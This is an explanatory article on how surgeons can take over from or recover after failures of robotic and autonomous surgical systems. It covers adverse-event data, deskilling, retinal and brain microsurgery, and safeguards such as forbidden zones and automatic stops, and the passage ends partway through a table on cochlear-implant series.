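*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* by Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), the largest study of malfunctions, analysed 10,624 reports to the FDA about robots for keyhole surgery from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries, though a report does not prove that the robot caused the harm.

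The most common malfunctions involved the instruments. Burnt or broken pieces fell into the patient in 14.7 per cent of reports, and electricity arced from an instrument in 10.5 per cent. In 8.6 per cent, or roughly 900 reports, instruments moved or operated in ways the surgeon had not intended. System errors accounted for 5 per cent and video problems for 2.6 per cent.

Teams restarted the system in 3.1 per cent of the reported events and switched to another method in 7.3 per cent, or nearly 800 events. As with the hip reports, these are not percentages of all operations, and a serious injury is more likely to be reported than a brief loss of the picture.

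Of the events in these reports, the unintended movements most closely resemble an autonomous robot going off course. But these surgeons were controlling the robots themselves, so they could spot a wrong movement more easily than a surgeon supervising an autonomous robot could.

### If no surgeon was already operating

Emergency conversion would probably take longer with an autonomous robot than with a teleoperated one, because the supervisor may first have to work out which vessel the robot cut, with blood filling the camera view.

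The design of the robot determines how quickly anyone can press on that vessel. SRT-H runs on a da Vinci, so a surgeon sitting at the console could in principle take control of the same arms. Once the surgeon had noticed the problem and switched control, the first step of the conversion would be much the same as today. If the surgeon is elsewhere in the room, or the robot can't be teleoperated, the first response has to come from whoever can get a hand or an instrument into the patient.

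Supervisors might also make fewer planned conversions. Surgeons who are operating can tell when the tissue planes are hard to find or each step is taking too long, and they can change their approach before something tears. A supervisor sees the same images but isn't doing the work, and may wait because the robot hasn't reported a problem. More conversions would then begin as emergencies. No one has measured this in patients, but researchers could test it by having surgeons supervise difficult simulated operations and recording when they convert.

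A hospital could reduce the delay by keeping a second trained surgeon in sterile clothing at the bedside during the risky steps. That would make takeover safer but remove much of the staffing benefit of an autonomous robot.

### Will surgeons still be able to do it by hand?

However the team removes the robot, the surgeon then has to perform an operation that they may no longer do often. *Robotic systems in total knee arthroplasty* recommends that anyone who uses a knee robot should also be fully qualified in the traditional operation. Surgeons who trained before the robots arrived can easily meet that standard, but younger surgeons may have had less practice with the traditional operation.

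In *Decline of open surgical experience for general surgery residents* (2020), Bingmer, Ofshteyn and colleagues found from national records that American trainees were getting less experience of open abdominal surgery as keyhole methods replaced it. Most of that change came from keyhole surgery in general, not from autonomous robots. But an autonomous robot would take away keyhole practice as well. The open operations that remain tend to be the ones too difficult for any other method, so trainees have to learn on those, with few straightforward cases to practise on.

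The number of operations is only an indirect measure of skill. More direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after it, a difference of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

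If the software caused the drop, experienced doctors lost a noticeable part of their ability within months. But there is good reason to doubt that it explains the whole drop. The patients before and after were different people, and the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The centres also did far more examinations in the second period, 1,382 compared with 795, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired.

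Even with the AI software's help, doctors in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Trials usually find that such software raises detection, so something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, had probably changed as well.

Even a firm result would apply only partly to surgery, because the doctors in Poland still steered the instrument themselves and the software only helped them see. The study therefore concerns their ability to notice things more than their manual skill. Losing that ability may be the greater worry for a supervising surgeon, who has to notice a problem before taking over.

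In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even though many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument.

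Surgeons' manual skills may not last as well as the pilots' did, because sewing a torn artery takes finer movements than flying straight and level. Still, the result suggests that emergency drills should include more than undocking. A team can learn to remove a robot in 20 seconds by repeating the same steps. A fuller drill would have the surgeon start from an unfamiliar view, with the robot partway through its task, and identify what has gone wrong without being told.

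## In which microsurgery can the human hand not take over?

Researchers built robots for some eye and brain operations because the targets are so small that the unaided hand was not steady enough. If one of these robots fails, the surgeon has to continue by hand without the added steadiness. A surgeon who takes over from a knee robot, by contrast, can finish with a saw.

Surgeons can sometimes take over even in microsurgery. Whether they can depends more on what they have to do next than on the size of the target. Pulling a needle out of a vein takes much less steadiness than holding it inside the vein for six minutes.

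### How steady is a hand?

A surgeon's hand tremor moves the tip of an instrument by about 100 micrometres (µm), roughly the width of a hair, according to *Evaluation of (Shared) Autonomy in Robot‐Assisted Vitreoretinal Surgery Using a Surgical Model* (Marinho, Koyama and colleagues, 2025). Surgeons want to inject blood vessels in the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and some of these vessels are narrower than 100 µm. The retina's innermost layer, the inner limiting membrane, is about 2.5 µm thick. The forces involved are usually below 7.5 millinewtons, the weight of about three-quarters of a gram.

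*Advantages of robotic assistance over a manual approach in simulated subretinal injections* (Ladha, Meenink and colleagues, 2021) measured how steadily nine eye surgeons could hold a needle. The surgeons injected coloured water under a layer of gelatin about as thick as a retina, once by hand and once with Preceyes, a teleoperated eye robot. The needle tip trembled by a median of 18 µm by hand (range 4 to 266 µm) and 1 µm with the robot (range 1 to 11 µm).

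A later review, *Subretinal Therapy* (Ladha, Caspers and colleagues, 2022), gives the ranges for the same test as 40 to 266 µm by hand and 1 to 2 µm with the robot. Those figures do not match the original results and make the hand look worse than it was. In the original results, the steadiest hand achieved 4 µm, which was better than the robot's worst result.

Drift was a bigger problem than tremor. During manual injections, which lasted a median of 29 seconds, the needle drifted a median of 212 µm from its starting point, enough to cross most of a 250 µm layer. The smallest drift by hand was 115 µm. With the robot, the median was 16 µm, even though the injections lasted longer. The researchers ran the test at the robot maker's conference stand, and company staff co-wrote the paper, but these facts don't easily explain such a large difference in drift.

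Surgeons can operate on some very thin targets by hand. Eye surgeons routinely peel off the inner limiting membrane this way, although it is 40 times thinner than the size of their tremor. They grip an edge with fine forceps and lift it away from the retina, so they do not have to hold the tip at an exact depth for long. Marinho and colleagues cite a comparison in which a robot eliminated injuries to the retina during a peeling task but took longer on average. A surgeon whose robot failed could therefore still finish the peel by hand, though less safely.

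### Injecting under the retina

In a subretinal injection, the surgeon injects a drug between the retina's light-sensing cells and the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), the layer underneath that keeps those cells alive. The fluid lifts the retina into a small blister called a bleb. RPE cells do not grow back, so a needle that goes too deep can permanently damage sight.

Surgeons already do this by hand in patients, for example to deliver Luxturna, a gene therapy for an inherited form of blindness. *Surgical Approaches to Retinal Gene Therapy* (Patel, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) describes the technique. The table follows the paper's steps and adds what a surgeon could probably do if a robot failed during each.

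| Step | Stop? | Withdraw? | Continue by hand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the gel that fills the eye | Yes | Yes | Yes, surgeons normally do this by hand |
| Bring the needle to the retina | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pierce the retina and halt above the RPE | Yes, but the eye keeps moving | Yes, leaving a small hole | Yes, with a higher risk of going too deep |
| Inject the drug while holding the needle still | The flow, yes | Yes, but some of the drug may leak out | Yes, but drift may widen the hole |
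| Take the needle out | Yes | This is the step itself | Yes, if the hand does not move sideways |
| Wash leaked drug out of the eye | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With a teleoperated robot like Preceyes, the surgeon would usually have to remove the robot's needle before continuing with a hand-held one. Surgeons have some practice at re-entering the retina, because in what Patel and colleagues call the two-step approach, they first raise a bleb with about 30 microlitres of salt solution, then inject the drug through the same hole. They make the hole near a recognisable blood vessel so they can find it again.

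The second entry is risky even when the surgeon has planned it. According to Ladha and colleagues' review, the retina has little elasticity, so moving the needle sideways or reinserting it can widen the hole and let the drug escape. Removing the needle also causes leakage, which the surgeon can reduce by leaving the tip in place for a while after the injection. If a robot fails halfway through, the surgeon may not be able to wait. Leaked gene therapy can inflame the eye and is expensive to replace, since Luxturna costs $425,000 per eye.

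*iOCT-guided simulated subretinal injections* (Maierhofer, Jablonka and colleagues, 2023) is the best available comparison of the hand with a robot. Two people injected 84 ex vivo pig eyes, half by hand and half by teleoperating a robot. They watched the needle's depth with optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to show the layers of the retina in cross-section. The researchers later excluded 12 eyes, mostly because of cloudy corneas and poor images.

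| Result | By hand | With the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Successful injections | 21 of 34 (61.8%) | 28 of 38 (73.7%) |
| Eyes with leakage | 58.8% | 23.7% |
| Eyes with RPE damage | 26.5% | 10.5% |
| Average time for a successful injection | 32 seconds | 120 seconds |

The robot clearly reduced leakage, but the difference in success could easily be due to chance (p = 0.279). Both operators had trained for the study but had no earlier experience of retinal surgery, so an experienced surgeon might do better by hand.

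However, every injection began in an eye that had not yet been injected. A surgeon taking over partway through might start with a hole in the retina and a half-filled bleb, and could succeed less than 61.8 per cent of the time. Even so, surgeons succeeded by hand often enough to rule out the claim that no surgeon could finish a subretinal injection.

### Stopping a needle inside the retina

The surgeon can finish by hand only if they stop the robot before it does permanent damage. The needle speeds in *A Feasible Workflow for Retinal Vein Cannulation in Ex Vivo Porcine Eyes* (Zhang, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2024) give an idea of how long the surgeon has to react. The robot normally moved the needle at 0.2 millimetres per second, a tenth of the kidney robot's cutting speed, but at 5.4 millimetres per second when it pierced a vein.

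Maierhofer and colleagues give the average thickness of the retina as about 250 µm. In their successful robotic injections, the needle went 83.1 per cent of the way from the surface to the RPE, which would leave about 42 µm. The table gives the time the needle would take to cover each of these distances at its speed. The middle column is for a needle entering at 45 degrees, close to the average angle in those injections.

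| Distance to the RPE | 0.2 mm/s, straight down | 0.2 mm/s, at 45 degrees | 5.4 mm/s, straight down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 µm, from the surface | 1.25 s | 1.8 s | 0.05 s |
| 42 µm, from the injection depth | 0.21 s | 0.30 s | 0.008 s |

If a slow needle fails to halt and the fault is visible as the needle enters the retina, a supervisor who reacts in 1 second can stop it just in time. If the needle fails to halt at the injection depth, nobody can stop it in time, because the 0.21 seconds available is less than the 0.231 seconds people took to press a button at a signal they were expecting.

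Designers could solve this by slowing the needle further. At 0.02 millimetres per second, the last 42 µm would take 2.1 seconds, and crossing the whole retina would take 12.5 seconds. The extra time is much less harmful here than in kidney surgery, because no clamp is cutting off the blood supply.

But the retina also moves. Breathing shifts it by 100 to 300 µm, according to measurements cited in Wu, Esfandiari and colleagues (2025), *Deep Learning-Enhanced Robotic Subretinal Injection with Real-Time Retinal Motion Compensation*. If a robot stops with its needle 42 µm above the RPE at the worst moment in the breathing cycle, the RPE reaches the needle in about 1 second when the retina rises and falls by 100 µm eight times a minute, and in about 0.3 seconds when it rises and falls by 300 µm ten times a minute.

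Stopping the robot with its needle in the retina is not safe unless the needle moves with the eye. EyeWiki's *Robotic-Assisted Vitreoretinal Surgery* describes robots mounted on the patient's head, which reduce movement between the instrument and the eye. A robot fixed to the table has to keep tracking the retina after the surgeon tells it to stop, using the same images that may have caused the fault. If the injection has not begun, backing the needle out is usually safer.

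### Injecting into a retinal vein

Retinal vein cannulation, an experimental treatment for a clot in a retinal vein, is harder to do by hand. The surgeon puts a fine needle into the blocked vein and injects a drug to dissolve the clot. The retina's branch veins are about 151 µm wide on average, and the needle has to stay inside the vein while the drug flows.

Zhang and colleagues' robot did this in ex vivo pig eyes, controlled by a person at a keyboard. It moved only while the person held down a key. The table gives the average time for each step and what a surgeon could probably do if an autonomous robot failed at that point in a living eye.

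| Step | Time | Stop? | Withdraw? | Continue by hand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the needle to the wall of the vein | 57 s | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pierce the vein, then pull back slightly to check | 44 s | Only between pushes | Yes, but the vein may bleed | Possible, but risky |
| Inject the drug | 68 s | The flow, yes | Yes, but the vein may bleed and the clot may remain | Unlikely for long enough |
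| Take the needle out | 20 s | Yes | This is the step itself | Yes |

A slow needle flattens the vein instead of entering it, so the user held down a key to pierce it with a quick push. In one eye, two pushes drove the needle in by 335 and 287 µm. At 5.4 mm per second, they would have lasted about 62 and 53 milliseconds, so the 48 µm difference corresponds to holding the key about 9 milliseconds longer.

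Nobody can react in time to stop a push that short, or a laser pulse in eye surgery. Zhang and colleagues found that users struggled to time the key consistently, and they plan to have software set the length of the push. De Smet, Meenink and colleagues (2016), in *Robotic Assisted Cannulation of Occluded Retinal Veins*, had already used a preset push on pig veins at least 80 µm wide, and it succeeded in all nine eyes. With a preset push, the surgeon can check the aim beforehand and the result afterwards, but cannot intervene during the push.

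Once the needle is in, the main difficulty is holding it there. Zhang and colleagues injected for about a minute but note that the injection can last around six minutes in people. Marinho and colleagues mention a robot that held the needle still for ten minutes in the first human operation of this kind. In the gelatin test, surgeons' hands drifted by a median of 212 µm in about half a minute, which is more than the width of an average branch vein.

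Surgeons have nevertheless tried the operation by hand. The review *Robotising vitreoretinal surgeries* describes a 2007 series by Feltgen and colleagues. After surgery, 46.2 per cent of patients had neovascular glaucoma, in which abnormal new vessels raise the pressure in the eye, and 23.1 per cent had a detached retina. In 15.4 per cent, the eye became shrunken and painful. These percentages would fit a group of only 13 patients, in which 15.4 per cent would be two people.

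These results do not prove that the operation "far exceeds the limitations of manual surgery", as the review claims, because a blocked retinal vein can cause neovascular glaucoma by itself, and the series did not compare manual with robotic surgery. But the complication rates are high enough that continuing by hand would be a poor backup plan.

A steadier hand-held tool might be a better backup. *Towards Robot-Assisted Retinal Vein Cannulation* describes a motorised instrument that cancels the surgeon's tremor, detects the puncture from the force on the needle, and then keeps the tip in place. Users tested it on an artificial model. A hospital could keep a similar tool ready in case the main robot broke down, though the surgeon would still be relying on a robot.

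### What could supervisors do in the autonomous trials?

The same group at Johns Hopkins University later automated the difficult parts of vein cannulation. In Zhang, Gehlbach and colleagues (2025), *Deep learning–based autonomous retinal vein cannulation in ex vivo porcine eyes*, one neural network predicted which way the needle should move, and two others identified when it touched the vein and when it went in. The robot succeeded in 18 of 20 still eyes, and in five of six eyes that the researchers moved to imitate breathing.

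The user did the easier tasks and supervised the robot during the critical steps. The researchers chose those steps partly because they require expert knowledge. A person who can do only the easier tasks could stop the robot but might not be able to take over from it.

A surgeon could also take over by steering the robot from a keyboard instead of picking up a needle. An experienced user of Zhang and colleagues' keyboard succeeded in 10 of 12 eyes. This rate was close to the autonomous robot's, and the trials were too small to distinguish the two. One failure came from air in the needle and the other from too little blood in the dead vein, so neither was a steering mistake. If the software fails but the motors and the OCT still work, a surgeon trained on the keyboard could take over and still have the robot's steadiness. If the arm itself fails, the surgeon can take over only by hand.

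A robot that corrects itself can make it harder to know when to step in. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Deep Learning-Driven Autonomous System for Retinal Vein Cannulation*, tested a robot on the veins of chicken embryos:

1. The surgeon selects a target on the microscope image.
2. The robot moves the needle over the target, then lowers it until the OCT image shows contact with the vein.
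3. The robot pushes the needle in quickly, and the software checks the image for a puncture.
4. If the software finds no puncture, the robot pulls the needle back by two-fifths of the depth and tries again, until it detects one.

The software identified the needle's position and the puncture with 85 per cent accuracy. If it misses a successful puncture, the robot will push again with the needle already inside the vein and could pierce the far wall. A supervisor who sees the puncture on the OCT image could prevent this by stopping the robot between pushes.

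Wu and colleagues put their checkpoint before the needle enters the retina. Their subretinal injection robot moves the needle to about 500 µm above the surface, predicts how the retina will move and compares the prediction with the actual movement. If the error is too large or the needle seems misaligned, someone repositions the needle by hand and starts again. At that height, the person has plenty of time and the eye is still unharmed.

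The needle's position was off by at most 43.5 µm above the retina but by as much as 200 µm inside it, where the needle blocked part of the OCT image. At one point the software placed the top of the retina below the RPE, which is anatomically impossible. A supervisor might recognise that this reading was wrong but could not tell the needle's true depth from it. The robot succeeded in only five of eight pig eyes, even though the researchers had opened the eyes and used the gentlest of the breathing movements they had studied.

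The strongest results come from a Chinese study of ARISE, an autonomous robot for injections inside the eye, published by Bian, Deng and Li in *Science Robotics* in January 2026. The robot locates its instrument by combining several camera views with data from other sensors, giving some sensors more weight than others. The researchers tested it on injections under the retina, into the central retinal vein and into a branch vein. After tests on phantoms, the robot succeeded in all 20 attempts at each type of injection in ex vivo pig eyes and all 16 attempts at each in living animals.

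All 48 injections in living animals succeeded, so we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 6 per cent, provided the injections were independent. They might not have been if one animal received several. Because no injection failed, the trial doesn't show whether a supervisor could have rescued a failing one.

ARISE's positioning errors were 79.87 per cent smaller than those of manual surgery and 54.61 per cent smaller than those of teleoperated surgery. This means the errors were about five times as large by hand as with ARISE, and 2.2 times as large by teleoperation. A surgeon who took over through the robot's controls would therefore lose much less accuracy than one who took over by hand.

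Autonomous robots do not always position instruments more accurately than the human hand. Marinho and colleagues asked six surgeons, each with more than ten years' experience of retinal surgery, to touch five marked points in a model eye with a needle. Their autonomous robot was about as accurate as the surgeons. The task requires only a brief touch, so drift in the surgeon's hand affects the result much less than it would if the needle had to stay inside a vein for several minutes.

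### Sewing tiny vessels

Surgeons also join blood vessels less than a millimetre wide by hand, for example when they reattach a finger. They work through a microscope, rest their hands on a support and use thread finer than a hair. These vessels are still several times wider than the tremor of a typical eye surgeon's hand, and the surgeon can pause after each stitch or replace a badly placed one.

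Surgeons can join lymph vessels by hand, although Ladha and colleagues' review gives this as an example of the delicate surgery that robots have made possible. The human trial that the review cites, *First-in-human robotic supermicrosurgery* (2020) by van Mulken, Schols and colleagues, compared a robot with surgeons who did the same operation by hand. The operation connected lymph vessels to veins to treat swelling of the arm after breast cancer. This kind of surgery deals with vessels 0.3 to 0.8 millimetres wide. With practice, the time per connection with the robot fell from 33 minutes to 16.

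The robot was teleoperated, but a takeover from an autonomous one could work in much the same way. The finished stitches would stay in place, clamps would hold back the blood, and the surgeon could continue from the next stitch. This would mainly require a surgeon who still sews such vessels regularly and a set of hand instruments on the table.

### Electrode threads too fine to handle

Some tasks exist in their current form only because a robot can do them. Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants, uses flexible threads to carry electrodes into the surface of the brain. Its paper *An Integrated Brain-Machine Interface Platform With Thousands of Channels* (2019) describes threads 4 to 6 µm thick, which are far too limp to push into tissue. A robot therefore hooks a needle thinner than a hair through a loop at the end of each thread, carries the thread into the brain and withdraws only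 the needle. It can place up to six threads a minute while avoiding blood vessels on the surface.

Neuralink says on its website that the human hand cannot insert these threads. The claim is plausible for this design, since a surgeon would have to catch a nearly invisible loop dozens of times and place each thread between vessels. It does not apply to flexible electrodes in general. Chung, Joo and colleagues (2019) implanted polymer electrodes in rats without a sewing robot by temporarily gluing them to stiff silicon supports, though they still needed equipment to position the supports.

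According to the 2019 paper, the surgeon can still adjust the position of a thread before each insertion while Neuralink's robot works. In 19 operations on rats, an average of 87.1 per cent of insertions succeeded, so the procedure did not depend on every thread going in.

If the robot broke down between insertions, the surgeon could leave the finished threads in place or remove the implant, then close the wound. A partly working implant may still be useful. Neuralink reported in 2024 that some threads had pulled out of its first patient's brain in the weeks after surgery, but he could keep using the device. If the robot lost power with its needle in the brain, however, someone would have to remove the needle without tearing tissue or a vessel, a danger similar to the one in the mouse experiment.

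### Finish, withdraw or neither

The cases fall into three groups, according to what a surgeon without the robot could do next.

| Without the robot, the surgeon can... | Examples |
|---|---|
| finish by hand | Sewing a small vessel; peeling the inner limiting membrane; a subretinal injection before the needle enters the retina |
| only withdraw | Electrode threads, between insertions; vein cannulation before the puncture, if the surgeon cannot do the rest safely by hand |
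| do harm even by withdrawing | A needle in the retina with the injection half finished; a needle inside a retinal vein; a needle in the brain |

The groups describe moments in an operation, so a patient can move from one to another within seconds. In Zhang and colleagues' keyboard trial, the steps from puncture to the end of the injection took about 111 of the procedure's 189 seconds, or 59 per cent. With a six-minute injection, they would take about 84 per cent. A robot failure at a random moment would therefore usually fall during these steps, when withdrawal could cause bleeding.

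The robot's design also affects how easily a surgeon can withdraw the instrument. In their review, Ladha and colleagues compare eye robots on features including "rapid exit", the ability to get the instrument out quickly. They credit hand-held and teleoperated devices with this, but not robots that share the tool with the surgeon's hand. One author was chief medical officer of Preceyes, which makes a teleoperated robot, so an independent test would be useful. Researchers could cut the power with the needle inside a pig's eye and measure how long surgeons take to remove it and how much damage they do.

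Every option carries some risk when a needle is in the retina, and the least harmful will often be to stop the flow and withdraw the needle. Some of the drug may leak out, but the surgeon can wash it from the eye. A needle left frozen in place as the patient breathes destroys retinal pigment epithelium (RPE) cells, which the surgeon cannot replace.

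## What protects the patient when a takeover would come too late?

If a fault would harm the patient before a person could react, the protection has to be in place beforehand. The surgeon can reject a bad plan before the robot carries it out, and designers can limit the robot's speed, force and range of movement. Software or a separate circuit can also stop the robot automatically, but somebody still has to finish the operation.

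### Approving the plan

When a surgeon approves the plan before the robot moves, they can take as long as they need to check it. This check prevents errors that are visible in the plan, such as a path that runs too close to a nerve.

HEARO, a Swiss robot that drills a narrow tunnel to the inner ear, relies heavily on this step. The tunnel is for a cochlear implant, a device that gives deaf people some hearing by electrically stimulating the hearing nerve. The drill has to pass the facial nerve, which moves the muscles of the face. *First Study in Men Evaluating a Surgical Robotic Tool* (Topsakal, Heuninck and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which the surgeon outlined the facial nerve on a scan and chose the path, and software checked that the path stayed far enough from the nerve. The team screened 32 scans and ruled out six because it could not plan a safe tunnel.

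Approving the plan doesn't protect the patient if the information behind it is wrong. The kidney-tumour robot's plan could have the position of a hidden tumour slightly wrong, and HEARO's could rely on a badly outlined nerve. The surgeon who drew that outline is then checking their own work. *Robotic middle ear access for cochlear implantation* (Caversaccio, Wimmer and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier team in Bern in which a surgeon, a neuroradiologist and an engineer made the plan together. A stricter check would be for a second person to outline the nerve without seeing the first outline.

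### Limits on speed, force and space

The Bern robot advanced its drill at 0.5 millimetres per second. Near the facial nerve, it drilled only 0.5 millimetres at a time, which took one second, and then withdrew the bit completely. Limits like these keep an error small until the next check, even if nobody notices it. They don't ensure that the path is correct. A drill that spends longer in the bone also has more time to heat the bone.

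A force limit stops a tool from pressing too hard. When HEARO opens the inner ear with a fine burr and the force reaches 2 newtons, roughly the weight of 200 grams, the robot advances more slowly. This makes the burr less likely to lurch forward when the last of the bone gives way. But nerves are much softer than bone, so a drill could cut into a nerve without reaching the limit.

A forbidden zone is a region around a vital structure that the software keeps the tool out of. The range check that blocked the mouse rig's impossible movement was a simple version of this, and HEARO keeps its burr from going deeper than the target the surgeon set. Zones work at any speed because the software can block a command before the motors carry it out.

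However, a zone protects only what someone has marked on the scan, and it is only as accurate as the registration. If the software keeps a cutter 2 millimetres from an artery but the registration is wrong by 3 millimetres in the worst direction, the cutter can go 1 millimetre into the artery while the software still places it outside the zone. In bowel or liver, the zone would also have to move with the tissue.

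A physical barrier avoids some of these problems. Labadie, Balachandran and colleagues (2014), in *Minimally-Invasive, Image-Guided Cochlear Implantation Surgery*, drilled to the inner ear without a robot. They made a small frame for each patient, attached it to the skull and guided the drill through a hole in it. The frame holds the drill in line even if the computers crash. But the team makes the frame from the plan, so if the plan were wrong, the frame would hold the drill on the wrong path.

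### Automatic stops

Some robots stop when a sensor detects a change that makes it unsafe to continue. According to *Advanced surgical tool* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), TSolution One pauses if a bone moves or its own arm shifts unexpectedly, and ROSA, a spine robot, stops if the patient's reference marker moves.

An automatic stop can react in milliseconds, but only to what its sensors measure. TSolution One's stop, for example, does not protect a tendon in the cutter's path. More sensitive sensors help only if they measure the right thing.

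### Stop, hold still or withdraw?

After a safeguard interrupts the robot, the robot must enter a safe state. Which state is safe depends on what the tool is doing at that moment.

| Safe state | Where it is right | Where it would do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A cutter milling a clamped bone | A needle in the retina, because the eye keeps moving |
| Hold still and keep gripping | A clamp on a bleeding vessel | A clamp on an artery that a healthy organ needs |
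| Withdraw | A needle in the retina before the injection begins | A clamp on a bleeding vessel |

When a milling robot stops, the cutter stops turning and the arm stays where it is. The rest of the cutting can wait, but withdrawing the arm would add a risk, because it would have to move again using position data that may have caused the fault.

A clamp on a bleeding vessel has to keep squeezing, which takes either power or a mechanical lock. An emergency stop that cuts the power and lets the jaws open restarts the bleeding. Pulling the closed clamp away could tear the vessel. But keeping the clamp closed can also do harm if it is blocking the artery to a healthy kidney.

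A needle in the retina usually needs to come straight back out because the eye keeps moving, but pulling a hooked instrument straight out would be wrong if it had caught on tissue.

One instrument can pass through several of these cases within seconds. A clip applier approaching a vessel can back away, but once its jaws are partly closed around the vessel, it should hold still. After closing the clip and opening its jaws, it can back away again. A robot that loses track of which step it is on could therefore enter the wrong safe state even though its motors and brakes work.

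Keeping track of the stage of the operation is difficult, and the software in the rabbit experiment usually identified a different stage from the surgeon. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, points out that a robot's gripper can close without holding anything securely. If the gripper has missed, the cause could be an outdated position, an unsuitable grasp or a late movement. The robot needs other measurements, such as the force between its jaws, to tell these causes apart.

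If the robot still can't tell which case it is in, it can choose the state with the less harmful mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a bleeding vessel does 100 times as much harm as gripping other tissue for too long. If p is the probability that the jaws are holding a bleeding vessel, then holding on is better when:

100p > 1 − p

This is true whenever p is above about 1 per cent. Designers could avoid some of this guesswork by giving each step of the plan its own safe state, which the surgeon would approve along with the movement.

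### The fallback

A safe state gives the team time, but they have to know what to do in that time. With the clamp, the motors would keep the jaws closed at first. If the motors lost power, a lock would hold the jaws shut while an assistant placed a second clamp by hand. The team would release the first clamp only after the second was in place. Each stage of a fallback should need less from the robot than the one before, because the fault may have disabled whatever the earlier stage relied on.

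The team also needs a rule for restarting the robot. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research on robots in several industries. In its examples, a robot that fails enters a safe mode or alerts a person, and a person must authorise the restart. This keeps the robot from resuming by itself and repeating the fault. The rule helps less if the person restarts the robot without finding out why it stopped.

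### A laser that checks the eye before each pulse

Excimer laser surgery uses pulses of ultraviolet light to reshape the cornea, the clear front of the eye. The patient is awake and looks at a target light, but nobody can keep an eye completely still.

The WaveLight EX500 laser measures the eye's position 1,050 times a second and can respond in as little as 2.5 milliseconds. According to *A novel scale for anxiety-related fixation instability during laser in situ keratomileusis*, the system takes an image, processes it, and verifies the eye's position with the next image before it releases a pulse.

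A person could not react fast enough to do this. If the eye moves sideways at 10 millimetres per second under a laser that fires 500 pulses a second, then in 2.5 milliseconds the eye moves 0.025 millimetres and the laser fires about one pulse. In the 0.231 seconds of a fast human reaction, the eye would move 2.3 millimetres and the laser would fire about 115 pulses. One misplaced pulse removes very little tissue, but a hundred could distort the cornea.

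The laser can usually steer its beam to follow the eye instead of stopping. *Excimer Laser Surgery* describes a system that monitors the eye's sideways position, rotation and height, and can block a pulse if any of these is wrong. It switches the laser off if the eye moves more than 0.5 millimetres up or down from its proper level, rather than following the change in height. The sideways tracker works independently of the other two, so the surgeon can switch them off and keep it running. The surgeon can also switch off the sideways tracker, which removes the protection altogether.

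Stopping the laser is unusually safe because no instrument is in the eye. The laser can skip a pulse and fire again a few milliseconds later, when the eye is back in position.

The tracker still has to be fast enough to follow the eye. *Eye-Tracker-Guided Non-Mechanical Excimer Laser Assisted Penetrating Keratoplasty* warns that some trackers, known as open-loop systems, do not account for movement that happens while they capture and process an image. Pulses that land too close together in time can also overheat the cornea, so newer lasers block each treated spot until it has cooled, as *Excimer laser 6th generation* explains. If someone had entered the wrong prescription, neither safeguard would detect it, and the tracker would accurately place every pulse of the wrong treatment.

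The laser fires only while the surgeon holds down a foot pedal. Lifting the foot is far too slow to correct for a darting eye, but it lets the surgeon stop for problems the tracker may not recognise, such as fluid on the cornea or a patient who is starting to panic. The surgeon can usually resume the treatment where it stopped, but the exposed tissue dries out during a long pause, and later pulses may then remove more of it than planned.

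### Drilling past a nerve that nobody can see

In ordinary cochlear implant surgery, surgeons remove bone behind the ear until they can see the way past the facial nerve. This injures the nerve in fewer than 1 per cent of patients. A robot can drill a much narrower tunnel, but the surgeon then cannot see the drill pass the nerve. Weber, Gavaghan and colleagues (2017), in *Instrument flight to the inner ear*, compare this to flying a plane by instruments, and argue that such robots need redundant control of whatever keeps the patient safe.

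The drill has very little room for error as it passes between the facial nerve and the chorda tympani, a thinner nerve that carries taste. Caversaccio's team accepted patients only if the gap between the nerves was at least 2.5 millimetres wide. In the narrowest gap allowed, the 1.8-millimetre drill leaves 0.4 millimetres beside the facial nerve and 0.3 beside the chorda tympani. At 0.5 millimetres per second, a drill heading straight for the facial nerve would cross that 0.4 millimetres in 0.8 seconds.

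The team therefore divided the drilling into stages:

1. The robot drills until it is 3 millimetres short of the facial nerve, then stops.
2. The team moves the robot away, puts a titanium rod in the tunnel and scans the head again. Software measures the distance between the tunnel and the nerve, and a neuroradiologist checks the images.
3. The system makes a second estimate of the drill's position by comparing the forces during drilling with the density of the bone on the scan.
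4. The surgeon decides whether the robot should continue or whether to convert to ordinary surgery.
5. If it continues, the robot passes the nerve in steps of 0.5 millimetres. At points along the way, a probe in the tunnel sends out small electric currents while electrodes in the face record whether the muscles respond. A response to a weak current suggests that the nerve is close.

The robot completed its work in six of the nine patients in Bern. In one of the other three, the scan showed the tunnel only 0.22 millimetres from the facial nerve, and in another it showed the tunnel too close to the ear canal. The third patient could not fit into the scanner properly, so the team had no image to check. Surgeons finished all three operations in the ordinary way, and every patient received an implant.

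Topsakal and colleagues then used HEARO on 25 patients in Belgium. *Retrospective evaluation of Facial nerve monitoring to prevent nerve damage* (Abari, Matulic and colleagues, 2025) reports on 33 patients, the largest series so far. The two series probably overlap, since the same surgeon did all the operations and three of the conversions match, so their totals should not be added.

| Series | Patients | Finished by the robot | Reasons for conversion |
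|---|---|---|---|
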